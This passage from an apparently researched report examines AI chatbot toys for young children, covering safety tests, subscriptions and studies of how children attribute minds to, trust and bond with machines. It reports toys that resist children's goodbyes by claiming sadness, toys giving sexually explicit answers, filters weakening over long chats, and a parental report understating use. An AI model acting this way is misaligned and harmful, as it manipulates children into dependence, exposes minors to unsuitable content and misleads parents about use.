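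Common Sense Media also judged 27% of the outputs in its assessment unsuitable for children. That figure covers problems from self-harm to risky advice, so it does not measure how often the toys encouraged attachment. The organization found that some toys could alert parents to certain dangerous subjects, though often late, and that none had a comparable safeguard against dependency.

### Subscriptions and time limits

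Some makers earn money after the sale. Miko sold a subscription called Miko Max for $14.99 a month or $99 a year, which unlocked games, videos and branded stories. The robot advertised it during play. Murray and colleagues found that the last of the four suggestions on its screen was sometimes a request to open subscriber-only content, whether or not the family had paid. FoloToy was introducing a subscription at $4.90 a month, and Curio had announced one.

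Some of the toys Common Sense Media tested would not work until a parent entered credit card details for a free trial. Others had monthly limits, such as 30 hours of free use. The organization connects these fees with the toys' claims of friendship. It thinks Bondu's follow-up messages push a child toward the point where the family has to pay.

This worry is reasonable, but many children would never reach the cap of an hour a day. The cap also protects the company from the cost of very heavy use. A child who uses the toy heavily and whose parents can't afford to continue has the most to lose. Common Sense Media expects such a child to be distressed when the toy stops, though its adult testers could not observe that.

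The AI toys in PIRG's 2025 tests gave parents little help in limiting use. Grok and Kumma had no time limits. Miko advertised daily limits and break reminders, but only for paying subscribers. The researchers bought a subscription and set a 30-minute limit with a break every 15 minutes. The robot carried on past both because the settings applied to a children's area in the phone app, not to the robot. Miko's weekly report for parents also understated use, showing 19 minutes in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour.

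### What the companies changed

The makers' best-documented responses concern sexual and dangerous content. FoloToy temporarily suspended sales of its AI toys after PIRG's 2025 report. When PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long sessions, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

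Alilo had less success with its plastic bunny, which it markets for children as young as three. The bunny's chatbot costs $4.99 a month. In December 2025 the company told NBC News that it was conducting a rigorous review. A year after its first failure, the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and so did a stuffed panda from GoLabs. Belsky reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026) that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged.

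OpenAI, whose models seem to power at least some of these toys, gave PIRG a more general answer in 2025. It cited its usage policies, which require companies that build on its models to keep minors safe and not expose them to age-inappropriate content such as graphic violence or sexual material. Those examples don't cover a toy that claims to be sad when a child leaves.

A toy that talks a child out of leaving can also raise the risk of unsafe content, because safety filters can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Daily Voice reports this problem in the panda and the bunny, and Kumma had shown it the year before.

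Kumma's improvement is weak evidence about retention-seeking behavior, because in 2025 it already let users leave more easily than the other two toys did. Grok was one of the two that resisted goodbyes. In 2026, PIRG's reported concern about Grok was that it listened to nearby conversations whenever it was switched on.

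## Do young children believe a talking machine has a mind?

A child who hears the toy robot Miko 3 say it would be very sad if she went away may believe it, or she may treat the sadness as part of a game. Psychologists asked children what objects can feel long before any toy could hold a conversation. In later studies with robots and voice assistants, many children attributed thoughts and feelings to the machines but also said the machines were not alive, or were more like computers than people. There is much less evidence about language models and children under seven.

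### Piaget's animism

In the 1920s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether things such as the sun, a bicycle or a stone could know or feel anything. He called the belief that they could "animism" and thought children gave it up gradually. In his account, children treat anything active as conscious until they are about six or seven. They then limit consciousness to things that move, including bicycles, and later to things that move on their own, such as the wind. They don't reserve it for animals until about 11 or 12. Piaget thought animism arose because a young child does not yet separate her own mind from the world, so she assumes that other things act on purpose as she does.

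Later researchers found that preschoolers know more than Piaget concluded. He had often asked about distant or puzzling things, and children did better with familiar animals and objects. *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010) summarizes the findings. Two-year-olds are surprised when an artifact moves by itself. Three- and four-year-olds think an animal's movement comes from within the animal, whereas a toy needs batteries or electricity to move. Three-year-olds also understand that animals, unlike ordinary objects, can grow, breathe and have feelings.

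Researchers still disagree about when children can reliably tell living from nonliving things. *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* cites some studies that put the age at four or five and others that put it at nine or ten. Plants probably explain part of the gap, because they are alive but don't visibly do much. Robots pose the opposite problem because they move and respond but aren't alive. In *Between living and nonliving*, Kim, Yi and Lee (2019) showed videos of humanoid robots to 120 children aged three to five. The four-year-olds relied on a robot's ability to move when judging whether it was alive.

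Children may deny that a machine is alive and still think it has a mind. According to Severson and Carlson, even four-year-olds rarely call a robot alive, but they often say that it can think and have emotions. Results vary with the machine and the questions. In one study of preschoolers who played with a robot dog, a quarter treated it as animate, half attributed biological properties to it, and two thirds attributed mental states to it. Reminding a child that her toy is not alive may therefore do little to change her belief that it gets lonely.

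### Why a talking toy seems to have a mind

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed the most widely used explanation of anthropomorphism, in which it depends on three factors: elicited agent knowledge, effectance motivation and sociality motivation.

Elicited agent knowledge is the knowledge that comes to mind when someone tries to make sense of an unfamiliar agent. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they tend to start with what they know about humans. Festerling and Siraj (2022), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, explain that this includes people's own inner experience and what they have learned about others. A toy that says "I," answers in a human voice, and remembers the name of the family dog brings this knowledge to mind. An adult can correct the first impression by thinking about microphones and servers, but a four-year-old knows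 little about either.

Making a talking toy look like a dinosaur may do little to keep children from treating it as if it were human. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 and found ten in which characters such as an emu, a penguin or a tree encouraged children to anthropomorphize. They conclude that coherent conversation is enough by itself to have this effect. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because some of these characters also had cartoon faces or moved in time with their speech.

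Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what is going on. If a toy suddenly changes the subject, a child can explain it by saying that the toy got bored. In some of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children said a chatbot was silent because it was hungry, tired, scared or dead. A doll with five recorded sentences soon becomes predictable, but a language model can keep surprising a child for months, so the child may keep needing such explanations.

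The last factor, sociality motivation, is the desire for company. *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, a 2019 study, describes how this desire leads people to look for social connections and, when necessary, to invent them. On this theory, a child should attribute more of a mind to her toy when she has nobody to play with than when a friend is visiting. A toy that introduces itself as her best buddy makes such a connection easier to invent.

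Research on children and language models has hardly tested the theory's predictions. Jayathilake and Ma sorted design features under the three factors after the studies were complete. A test would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by giving some children a predictable toy and others an erratic one with the same voice.

### Robovie in the closet

The best-known experiment on children's moral feelings about a robot involved older children. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues studied 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that talked about an aquarium, asked for a hug and played I Spy. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it anymore. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said the remark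 had hurt its feelings. At the closet door, it said it was scared.

A hidden operator controlled Robovie, so it could do more than other robots of the time. At the end of a 50-minute interview, the interviewer mentioned that another child suspected someone at a computer was controlling the robot, and 81% of the children disagreed.

| Child's answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
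| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Across all ages, 54% thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. By comparison, 98% would have objected to putting a person there, and none objected to putting a broom there. To pass a stricter test of moral judgment, a child had to say that the act was wrong, that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or Robovie's well-being. For Robovie, 31% passed, compared with 74% for a person. Few children objected to owning Robovie (14%) or selling it (11%).

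However, Robovie had just told the children that it had feelings and was afraid. Kahn and colleagues did not include a version in which the robot did not protest, so we can't tell how many children would have thought it was afraid if it hadn't said so. Some may have believed what it said. AI toys that describe themselves as sad or happy similarly prompt children to believe they have feelings.

### A category between person and object

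Kahn and colleagues also asked whether Robovie was a living being. Of the children, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. One child called the robot "half living, half not." The researchers suggested that such robots may belong to a new category in children's thinking. They compared the question to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow, when orange is its own color.

Severson and Carlson set out what evidence would support the idea that children see robots as a separate kind of being. Children's descriptions of robots would have to cut across the usual categories and reflect real beliefs, not pretense. Children might also think a robot does what a person does by different means, much as a fish breathes through gills. The descriptions should persist as children grow up, and children raised with more capable robots should be more likely to see them this way.

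Many children call the same machine both intelligent and not alive, which is good evidence that their descriptions cut across the usual categories. It is less certain whether these descriptions persist as children get older. In the Robovie study, the 15-year-olds attributed less of a mental life to the robot than the 9-year-olds did, although 70% of the 15-year-olds still called it intelligent. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom ran three studies with a total of 415 participants. They found that older children were more likely to deny that robots can experience anything, which brought their answers closer to those of adults, who overwhelmingly denied it.

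A child's refusal to call a talking machine either "living" or "not living" is weak evidence that she has formed a new category for it. A child who can't decide whether a bat is a bird or a mammal has not invented a third kind of animal. She may be unsure or lack a word for what she means.

### What changes between ages 4 and 11

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about two machines that many children have at home, Alexa and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, and about Nao, a humanoid robot used in research. The children watched a short video of each machine (up to 20 seconds) and then said whether it could think, feel pain, get scared and so on. If they said yes, the interviewer asked how much, and each answer was scored from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

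The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers called experience, mind and moral treatment. Experience covered bodily sensations and emotions, while mind covered things such as thinking and knowing good from bad. For Alexa, answers about being upset and having feelings were grouped with answers about thinking rather than with those about hunger or pain. The children seemed to picture Alexa as something that could think and feel without a body.

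On the mind questions, Alexa averaged 1.06, Nao 1.19 and the Roomba 0.66. Children thus attributed nearly as much of a mind to Alexa, which has only a voice, as to Nao, which also has a face and limbs. Scores fell by about 0.16 points with each year of age. Applying that slope to Alexa's average gives a score of roughly 1.6 at age four, between "a little bit" and "a medium amount," and about 0.5 at age eleven. Experience scores fell faster, by 0.18 to 0.25 points a year depending on the machine.

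When children were told that Alexa had said something that made a person cry, only 24% thought that it had done so on purpose, but 79% thought that it could have chosen not to. The odds of saying that a machine had such a choice fell by 37% with each year of age. Children didn't begin to see that its programming might leave it no alternative until they were about ten. A child who thinks that a toy chooses its words is likely to believe that a toy that says "please stay" wants the child to stay.

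Children of all ages rated Alexa and Nao as more like a computer than a person. On a scale from 0 (very like a computer) to 5 (very like a person), Alexa averaged 1.07 and Nao 2.08. The scale had no option for something that was neither, so it could not show whether children thought of the machines as a separate category.

Young children tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, and Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the youngest children's scores. This tendency probably doesn't explain the whole age difference, because the difference also appeared on the question about choice, which asked whether a machine "had to" act or "could choose" and so had no yes answer. But the researchers compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew. Most of the interviews also took place before April 2020, when Alexa could not hold the kind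 of conversation that a language model can.

### Five- and six-year-olds with a language model

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*. They invited 23 children aged five and six to a laboratory to make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child told one story with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both, spending up to ten minutes on each story. A researcher checked every reply before Fluffo spoke it.

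Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. Each scale had five questions, so a score of 5 meant the child answered yes to all of them.

| Ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
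| Feeling, such as being happy or sad | 3.57 | 4.86 |

Parents scored higher on all four scales, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers dropped a fifth scale, on wishes and intentions, because more than half of the children gave incomplete answers. That scale would have been useful here because when a toy asks a child to stay, its words express a wish.

Fluffo's highest scores may not be mistakes, because the system did pick up the children's speech and use it in the story. A child who said that Fluffo could hear was partly right. Questions about feelings are a better test of anthropomorphism, and the children disagreed most on these. Scores ranged from 0 to 5, so at least one child said Fluffo had none of the listed feelings and at least one said it had all of them.

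Children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo did not take more turns in the conversation, and their scores did not predict which session they liked best or whom they would choose for another story. With so few children, the study could have missed weaker relationships. Turn-taking was also a rough measure of interest. The children exchanged turns more than four times as often with a parent as with Fluffo, perhaps partly because Fluffo's replies were long and the researcher had to check them first.

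Of the 19 children who named a favorite session, eight chose Fluffo alone, seven chose Fluffo with a parent and four chose the parent alone. These choices are weak evidence of whom the children were fonder of, because only two of the 23 had used an AI chatbot before and a talking panda is more novel than a parent. When asked about a future story, half of the 20 who answered wanted both Fluffo and a parent.

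The children also wore a cap that used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The clearest result, based on 18 children, was in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area people use when they think about what others know or intend. When children were with Fluffo alone, this area was more active in those who had given Fluffo higher scores for perceiving (a correlation of 0.68). When a parent joined in, it was less active in children who had given higher scores (a correlation of −0.66). With the parent alone, there was no relationship. Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo can see and hear works harder to guess its intentions, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining what the machine is doing.

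The drop could have simpler explanations. The joint session always came last, when the children were used to Fluffo and may have been tired. The researchers also measured activity in each session against the average of all three. A child who was above that average in one session therefore had to be below it in another, so the two correlations are partly the same finding.

In an exploratory analysis, children with more activity in this area during the session with Fluffo alone also reported feeling more scared at the end of the visit. The researchers did not correct this result for the number of comparisons they made. The average fear rating was only 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, so few children can have been very scared. All the children were white, and most of their parents had a university degree.

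This section relies heavily on a study of 23 children because there are so few others. Only seven of the 35 studies (20%) in Jayathilake and Ma's review included children in Piaget's preoperational stage, from about two to seven years old, while 21 included 12-year-olds. Jayathilake and Ma counted a study under every stage that its age range overlapped, so some of the seven may have involved only a few young children. Of the 35 studies, 28 used models from OpenAI. Most were also short, often with a single session, so the review can't show what a four-year-old thinks of a toy after living with it for three months.

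### Belief, pretense or politeness

A five-year-old who says Fluffo has feelings may believe it. She may also be playing along, as she would if someone asked whether her teddy bear was hungry, or giving the answer she thinks the adult wants.

Young children who treat a machine as if it had a mind may well be pretending. Severson and Carlson report that about two thirds of children aged three to seven have invisible companions, give personalities to objects or act out characters. The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that people treat robots much as they treat characters in a play, responding to them without forgetting that they are depictions. Rachel Severson and Shailee Woodard, in a study in the collection *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Anthropomorphism*, found more anthropomorphism among children who did more role play. That could mean that some anthropomorphism is a kind of play,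 or that a good imagination helps with both.

Severson and Carlson also point out that a child makes up a stuffed rabbit's personality herself but not a robot's, which is a reason to doubt that children are pretending with robots. Children usually know when a character is made up, and from about the age of four they understand that storybook characters are not real. Santa Claus is an exception, largely because adults insist that he exists. An AI toy has some of the same support when a parent tells the child that it is her friend, or when the packaging describes it that way.

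Kahn and colleagues argued that the children who met Robovie were not pretending, because they kept to their views through a long interview and behaved accordingly. But behavior is weak evidence of what children believe about a machine. Severson and Carlson describe experiments in which adults gave a computer more polite feedback when the computer itself asked for it, even though the same adults said that computers don't merit politeness. A child may likewise hug a robot without believing it has a mind.

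A more direct method is to ask children whether they are pretending. In doctoral research that Kahn and colleagues cite, Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and other things, including a stuffed animal. When a child said one of them could feel, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Children often said they were pretending about the stuffed animal, but not about Pleo. This is the best evidence that school-age children mean what they say about robots. The finding may not hold for four-year-olds, who might find it hard to answer a question about their own pretending.

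Politeness toward the robot or the interviewer can affect children's answers. In the Robovie study, the robot complimented the children on their orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange, and 58% did not correct it. When asked why, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward, and one child did not want to embarrass a new acquaintance. Such politeness suggests that the child thinks the robot can feel embarrassed. Politeness toward the interviewer is a bigger problem because it can lead a child who has no opinion to say yes.

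Researchers can check whether children are saying yes out of habit by asking the same questions about an ordinary object. Kim and colleagues asked only about Fluffo and a parent, and nearly every correct answer about the parent was yes. The children's lower scores for Fluffo show that they were not agreeing to everything, but without a lamp or a stuffed panda for comparison, we don't know how many of their yeses came from habit. The reasons children give also help. Two 10-year-olds in Flanagan's study said it was wrong to yell at a machine, one because the noise might break its microphone and the other because the robot would feel sad. Choices with consequences can provide another check, such as the donations Reinecke and colleagues used in one experiment.

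Brain measurements are limited evidence of whether a child believes a machine has a mind. Severson and Carlson discuss the theory that children imagine a pretend character's point of view the same way they imagine a real person's. If so, the brain activity that Kim and colleagues recorded could come from a child who believed Fluffo had a mind or from one who was absorbed in pretend play.

A child can also hold both attitudes. In eight of the studies they reviewed, Jayathilake and Ma found what they call dual consciousness, in which a child might explain that people programmed the chatbot and then ask what its favorite color is. One useful part of dual consciousness is recognizing a chatbot's statements about its own limits. They report no sign of this in the youngest children, but there were only seven studies of that age group, and perhaps none of the researchers looked for it.

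The balance between belief and pretense may also depend on who creates the character. Severson and Carlson expected children who helped build or control a robot to treat its personality more as they treat a stuffed animal's. Researchers could test this with the ToyTalk system, which children aged 7 to 9 used to write personalities for their own toys. They could compare how children who wrote their toy's character and children who received the same toy ready-made answer Severson's question about pretending.

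## Do young children trust what a machine tells them?

Three- and four-year-olds usually accept new words from a robot or voice assistant that has named familiar things correctly, and they doubt one that has made obvious mistakes. In some experiments they prefer the machine to a person. But nearly all of this research used scripted machines whose errors were easy for a preschooler to spot, such as calling a cup a ball, and a language model's errors are rarely that easy to notice.

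### The selective-trust experiment

Children can't check for themselves that dinosaurs are extinct, so they rely on what others tell them, which psychologists call trust in testimony. According to OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, even preschoolers track how reliable their human informants are. The selective-trust experiment tests whether they do the same with machines.

In 2024, Stower, Kappas and Sommer published a typical trust experiment with 111 children aged three to six, who watched videos online with a parent's help. Dolan (2024) describes the procedure in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*. A human and a robot first named familiar objects. Some children saw both get every name right, while others saw either the human or the robot get them wrong. The researchers then showed each child an object the child had never seen and asked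 whether the child wanted to ask the human or the robot for its name. The human and the robot gave it different made-up names, and the child said which one was correct. Since the child could not already know the name, the answer showed whom the child trusted.

The children favored whichever speaker had been accurate. When both had been accurate, they favored the robot, and this preference was stronger among the younger children.

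### Robots and people as teachers

Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, reported two studies with 102 three-year-olds, which they published in full in 2020. Each child learned new names from a pair of robots or a pair of inanimate machines. The children trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, and more so if they thought the devices had minds. In an interview for BOLD's *The social robot teacher*, Brink said that trust depended most on whether the robot seemed able to think, decide or know things. Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to earn the trust of children this age. But the researchers did not control what each child believed about the devices, so a child who liked a robot might have been more willing both to think it had a mind and to believe what it said.

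Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, showed each of 120 Singaporean children aged three to five only one speaker, either an adult or a robot, who named familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. They then tested whether the child would accept new names from the same speaker. They divided the children at the median age, about four years and seven months (Neuroscience News, *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans*). The younger children trusted an inaccurate adult more than an inaccurate robot, while the older ones distrusted both.

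Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) found much the same in *Living in a digital ecology*, which also tested voice assistants. They assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, to a voice assistant, robot or human that was either accurate or inaccurate. The children judged both machines by their past accuracy but trusted humans even after they made mistakes. This suggests that young preschoolers are more critical of machines than of people.

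This result and the preference for robots in the 2024 study come from different situations, so they don't necessarily conflict. Children favored the robot when neither speaker had made a mistake, and they were more forgiving of humans after mistakes. A four-year-old who has heard only one speaker may also be reluctant to reject what an adult told her, whereas with two speakers on the screen she can pick the more interesting one.

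The effect of age also looks contradictory. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave Canadian children a choice between a robot that named things correctly and a human who did not. Three-year-olds had no clear preference, while five-year-olds tended to side with the robot. In the 2024 study, older children leaned more toward the human, especially when the human was reliable. Both patterns make sense if children give more weight to accuracy as they grow older and less to whether the speaker is a human or a robot.

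A machine's appearance seems to matter little by age five. The New Daily (2023) reports that Baumann's team repeated the experiment with Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, instead of the humanoid Nao, and the older children still tended to follow the robot. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports a similar age difference when the informants used gestures instead of words. Five-year-olds followed accurate robots that showed few signs of a mind, but three-year-olds hesitated to choose a competent robot over an incompetent human.

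### Believing a fact and telling a secret

A child may believe what her toy tells her about spiders and still not tell it that she broke a vase. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "competency trust", the belief that a speaker is competent or reliable, from "social trust", the belief that someone will keep their word. Researchers measure social trust by asking children whether a robot could keep a secret, or by recording how much children tell it about themselves.

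After the naming task in the 2024 experiment, the children said whom they would rather tell a secret to and whom they wanted as a friend. They generally chose the robot, and its mistakes did not necessarily put them off. They were also more likely to think an unreliable human had acted on purpose than to think an unreliable robot had. The robot's errors therefore made the children trust it less about names but did much less to reduce its appeal as a companion. However, the children were choosing between two strangers on video, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would confide in a robot rather than a parent.

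A person's factual errors can also reduce children's social trust in them. In *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, a field study of 240 children aged three to six, an unfamiliar adult said things the child knew to be either true or false, then tried to lead the child elsewhere on the school grounds. When the adult was a woman, children were less willing to go with her if she had been wrong. No comparable study has tested whether a toy's factual errors make a child less willing to do what it suggests.

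A few researchers have recorded what children tell a robot. The review by Stower and colleagues includes two groups of children aged four and five, one of 14 and one of 29, who were tested at daycare centers to see whether they would reveal a secret. Across these groups and several studies of children aged 7 to 12, the reviewers found no consistent difference between what children told a robot and a human interviewer. The samples were too small to show that children confide in both equally.

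The meta-analysis, which pooled 20 studies with participants aged 3 to 17, also suggests that human-like features can affect the two kinds of trust differently. In an analysis of both kinds together, these features lowered competency trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation (−0.256, p = 0.008). The estimate for social trust was positive (0.179), but it could easily have been due to chance.

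This result is shaky. When the researchers analyzed competency trust alone, the estimate became positive (0.168) and was no longer statistically significant. A typical study had about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and a reliable comparison would need nearly 500 children per group. "Human-like" also covered very different things, including real human interviewers and robots that made mistakes.

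The 2025 experiments in *The Minds That Matter* compared children's trust in a robot presented as able to think and one presented as able to feel. From about seven and a half, children preferred to learn words from the thinking robot, but they had no such preference when deciding which robot to imitate in a social situation. Younger children did not favor the thinking robot in the word task, so presenting a toy as clever may matter less to a four-year-old than to an eight-year-old.

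### Voice assistants and the kind of question

Children's trust in voice assistants depends on what they want to know. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's trust in and learning from voice assistants*, ran two studies, each with 40 children aged four or five and 40 aged seven or eight. In the first, children heard a voice assistant and a human answer the same questions. The older children were more inclined than the younger ones to trust the assistant on facts and the human on personal information about the experimenter, who was the human's friend. In the second study, children chose whom to ask, and the same difference appeared. Neither having a voice assistant at home nor beliefs about what each source could know explained the choices.

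*Phone a Friend or Ask Alexa?* (Streble, Gregg and colleagues, 2020), an early report from the same research group, describes the younger children's errors more precisely. The younger children trusted neither source more for lasting facts, but they were more likely to believe the device about personal facts. So a talking toy that claims to know what a child's friend thinks of her might convince a four-year-old more easily than an eight-year-old.

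Four- to six-year-olds strongly favored voice assistants on science questions in two experiments with 310 American children. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 143 children to choose between an assistant and another child, and 167 to choose between an assistant and a teacher. Each child first decided whom to ask a question such as how fish breathe underwater. The experimenter then read out two answers. One explained that gills move oxygen from the water into the fish's blood, while the other only repeated that fish breathe underwater.

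Most children chose the assistant over both the other child and the teacher, and they tended to rate even its circular explanations as good. Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of a voice assistant's explanations, but their second experiment only partly supports this. Across all five questions, children sided with the assistant more often when it gave the real explanation. When the teacher gave the real explanation and the assistant gave the circular one, children were evenly split over whether the teacher or the assistant was better at answering science questions.

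The comparison also favored the assistant, because children chose the device they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google Home), while the teacher was a stranger in a picture. The researchers asked whose answer the children liked, which is not quite the same as whose they believed. An experimenter read everything aloud, so no child heard the device speak.

An earlier experiment reportedly found the opposite. According to iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa's Answers*, Chinese children aged five to eight overwhelmingly trusted their teacher over a voice assistant on questions such as how long Mars takes to orbit the sun, even when the teacher was wrong. This is a brief account on a technology site, so the details may not be reliable. If it is accurate, the results could conflict because of differences in country, in children's familiarity with the devices, which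 has grown over time, or in the questions asked. The questions could matter because children can judge whether an explanation of breathing makes sense, but have to rely on their trust in the speaker when the answer is just a number of days.

### Going along with a wrong answer

In 2018, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues tested whether robots could pressure people to give wrong answers, using a method the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s to study conformity among adults. Participants looked at a line and said which of three others was the same length. Three small Nao robots answered the same questions, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

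The 43 children, aged seven to nine, chose the right line 87% of the time when alone and 75% of the time with the robots. Of their wrong answers with the robots, 74% matched the robots' answers. Adults went along with other people's wrong answers but not with the robots'.

Some children may have conformed to avoid standing out, without believing the robots. Others may have thought the robots saw the lines better, which is plausible because the children made some mistakes even when alone. Three robots that agree also create group pressure, which a single toy does not. The experiment shows that children of this age sometimes repeat a machine's error when the correct answer is in front of them, but it didn't test how readily they would believe a single machine on a question of fact.

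Later evidence supports the age difference, with some exceptions. According to *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a 2026 paper on a robot's incorrect mathematical solution, children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies. But *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* cites research in which adults conformed.

### Language models that make mistakes

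Researchers scripted the machines in these experiments to make errors at chosen moments. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a language model to talk with 12 children aged 8 to 10 in a biology game, but still controlled its main mistake. The children read a card about the topic and formed an opinion. The agent then gave a partly wrong suggestion, and the child could accept it, question it or look for evidence.

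Only one of the 11 children with usable sessions accepted the suggestion. Five questioned it, three looked for evidence and two made no choice. This is encouraging, but the game had just taught the children the relevant facts and offered them ways to disagree, and an AI toy normally does neither.

The researchers also compared a friendly, partner-like agent with a more tool-like one. All four children who used the partner-like version questioned its suggestion, so its friendliness did not stop them from disagreeing. The results for the tool-like version are harder to interpret because the paper lists four children in each group but reports choices for five in the tool-like group.

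Older children may also prefer humans for questions about their own health. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 who they would rather go to with such questions. They chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but an unspecified grown-up only 60% of the time. The children stated a preference and did not judge actual answers. Neither this study nor the biology game included children under seven.

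### When errors are rare and hard to see

In the naming experiments, a child hears several mistakes in a row about objects she knows. But she is most likely to ask a language model about things she doesn't know, so she can't tell when it is wrong. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily spotted ChatGPT's errors on those subjects. Children were more likely to trust such systems too much on unfamiliar subjects.

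Suppose, hypothetically, that a toy gets 5% of its answers wrong and a five-year-old can recognize one in ten of those errors. She would notice a mistake about once in every 200 answers. If she asked 50 questions, two or three of the answers would probably be wrong, but there would be a 78% chance that she noticed no mistakes at all. Her ability to judge a speaker by its record would hardly help her, because the toy's record would look nearly perfect to her.

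Children may also be less likely to check what a machine tells them if it is almost always right. Neuroscience News' *Helping Kids Fact-Check in the Age of Misinformation* describes an experiment in which children had to decide whether all Zorpies, an invented alien species, had three eyes. Children who had already seen some false claims checked more carefully than those who had seen only accurate ones. Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles* gives the children's ages as four to seven. The experiment did not involve a chat agent, but it suggests that children may need to notice a few of a toy's errors before they start to doubt it.

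A chat agent could instead tell the child when it is unsure. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites evidence that learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. But this could make the agent less popular with young children, who may trust it less than one that always has an answer. MIT Technology Review reports that voice assistants often answered "I don't know" when children asked about unicorns or Santa Claus, and that the children found them less trustworthy as a result.

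## Do young children form bonds with chat agents, and are these attachments?

Young children often show affection for chat agents, sometimes within minutes of meeting one. But no study has yet shown that a young child is attached to one in the strict sense of relying on that particular agent for safety and comfort. Most of the evidence comes from parents' questionnaires and short play sessions, neither of which tests attachment.

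### What parents' questionnaires measure

In 2014, Bond and Calvert published a questionnaire on young children's parasocial relationships with media characters. Parents of children aged eight or under answered questions about their child's favorite character. The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers called character personification, social realism and attachment. Roughly, personification means treating the character as someone with thoughts and feelings, and social realism means believing the character is real.

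Children with stronger parasocial relationships tended to have toy versions of the character, see it often and respond to it as if it could hear them, and their parents tended to encourage the relationship. Digital Wellness Lab presents these findings as a description of how such relationships develop. But the parents filled in only one questionnaire, so the findings don't show which came first. A parent may buy the toy because the child already loves the character. If the description is right, an AI toy should be especially likely to foster a strong relationship, because it is both the character and the toy, is in the child's home, and answers when the child speaks.

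*Parent reports of children's parasocial relationships with conversational agents* (Hoffman, Owen and Calvert, 2021) applied the same idea to voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. According to the Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed Surveys*, a summary from Calvert's research group, 70 of the 92 parents who responded had a voice assistant. The main analysis covered 58 children aged 3 to 10, with an average age of about five and a half. It found the same three dimensions as in children's relationships with media characters.

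The researchers concluded that children develop close emotional ties with artificial beings, but the three dimensions alone don't show this. They come from factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together from one family to the next. Suppose parents rate from 1 to 5 how much a voice assistant comforts their child and how safe the child feels with it. If half the parents answer 1 to both questions and the other half answer 2 to both, factor analysis finds a shared dimension, just as it would if the answers were 4 and 5. Judging whether the ties are close requires the scores themselves. A sample of 58 is also small for this method, so another group of families might produce different dimensions.

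The survey also linked children's conversations with the assistant to their emotional relationship with it, and the researchers describe the link as running in both directions. Since they surveyed the parents only once, we can't tell whether talking to the assistant made children fonder of it or children who were already fond of it talked to it more.

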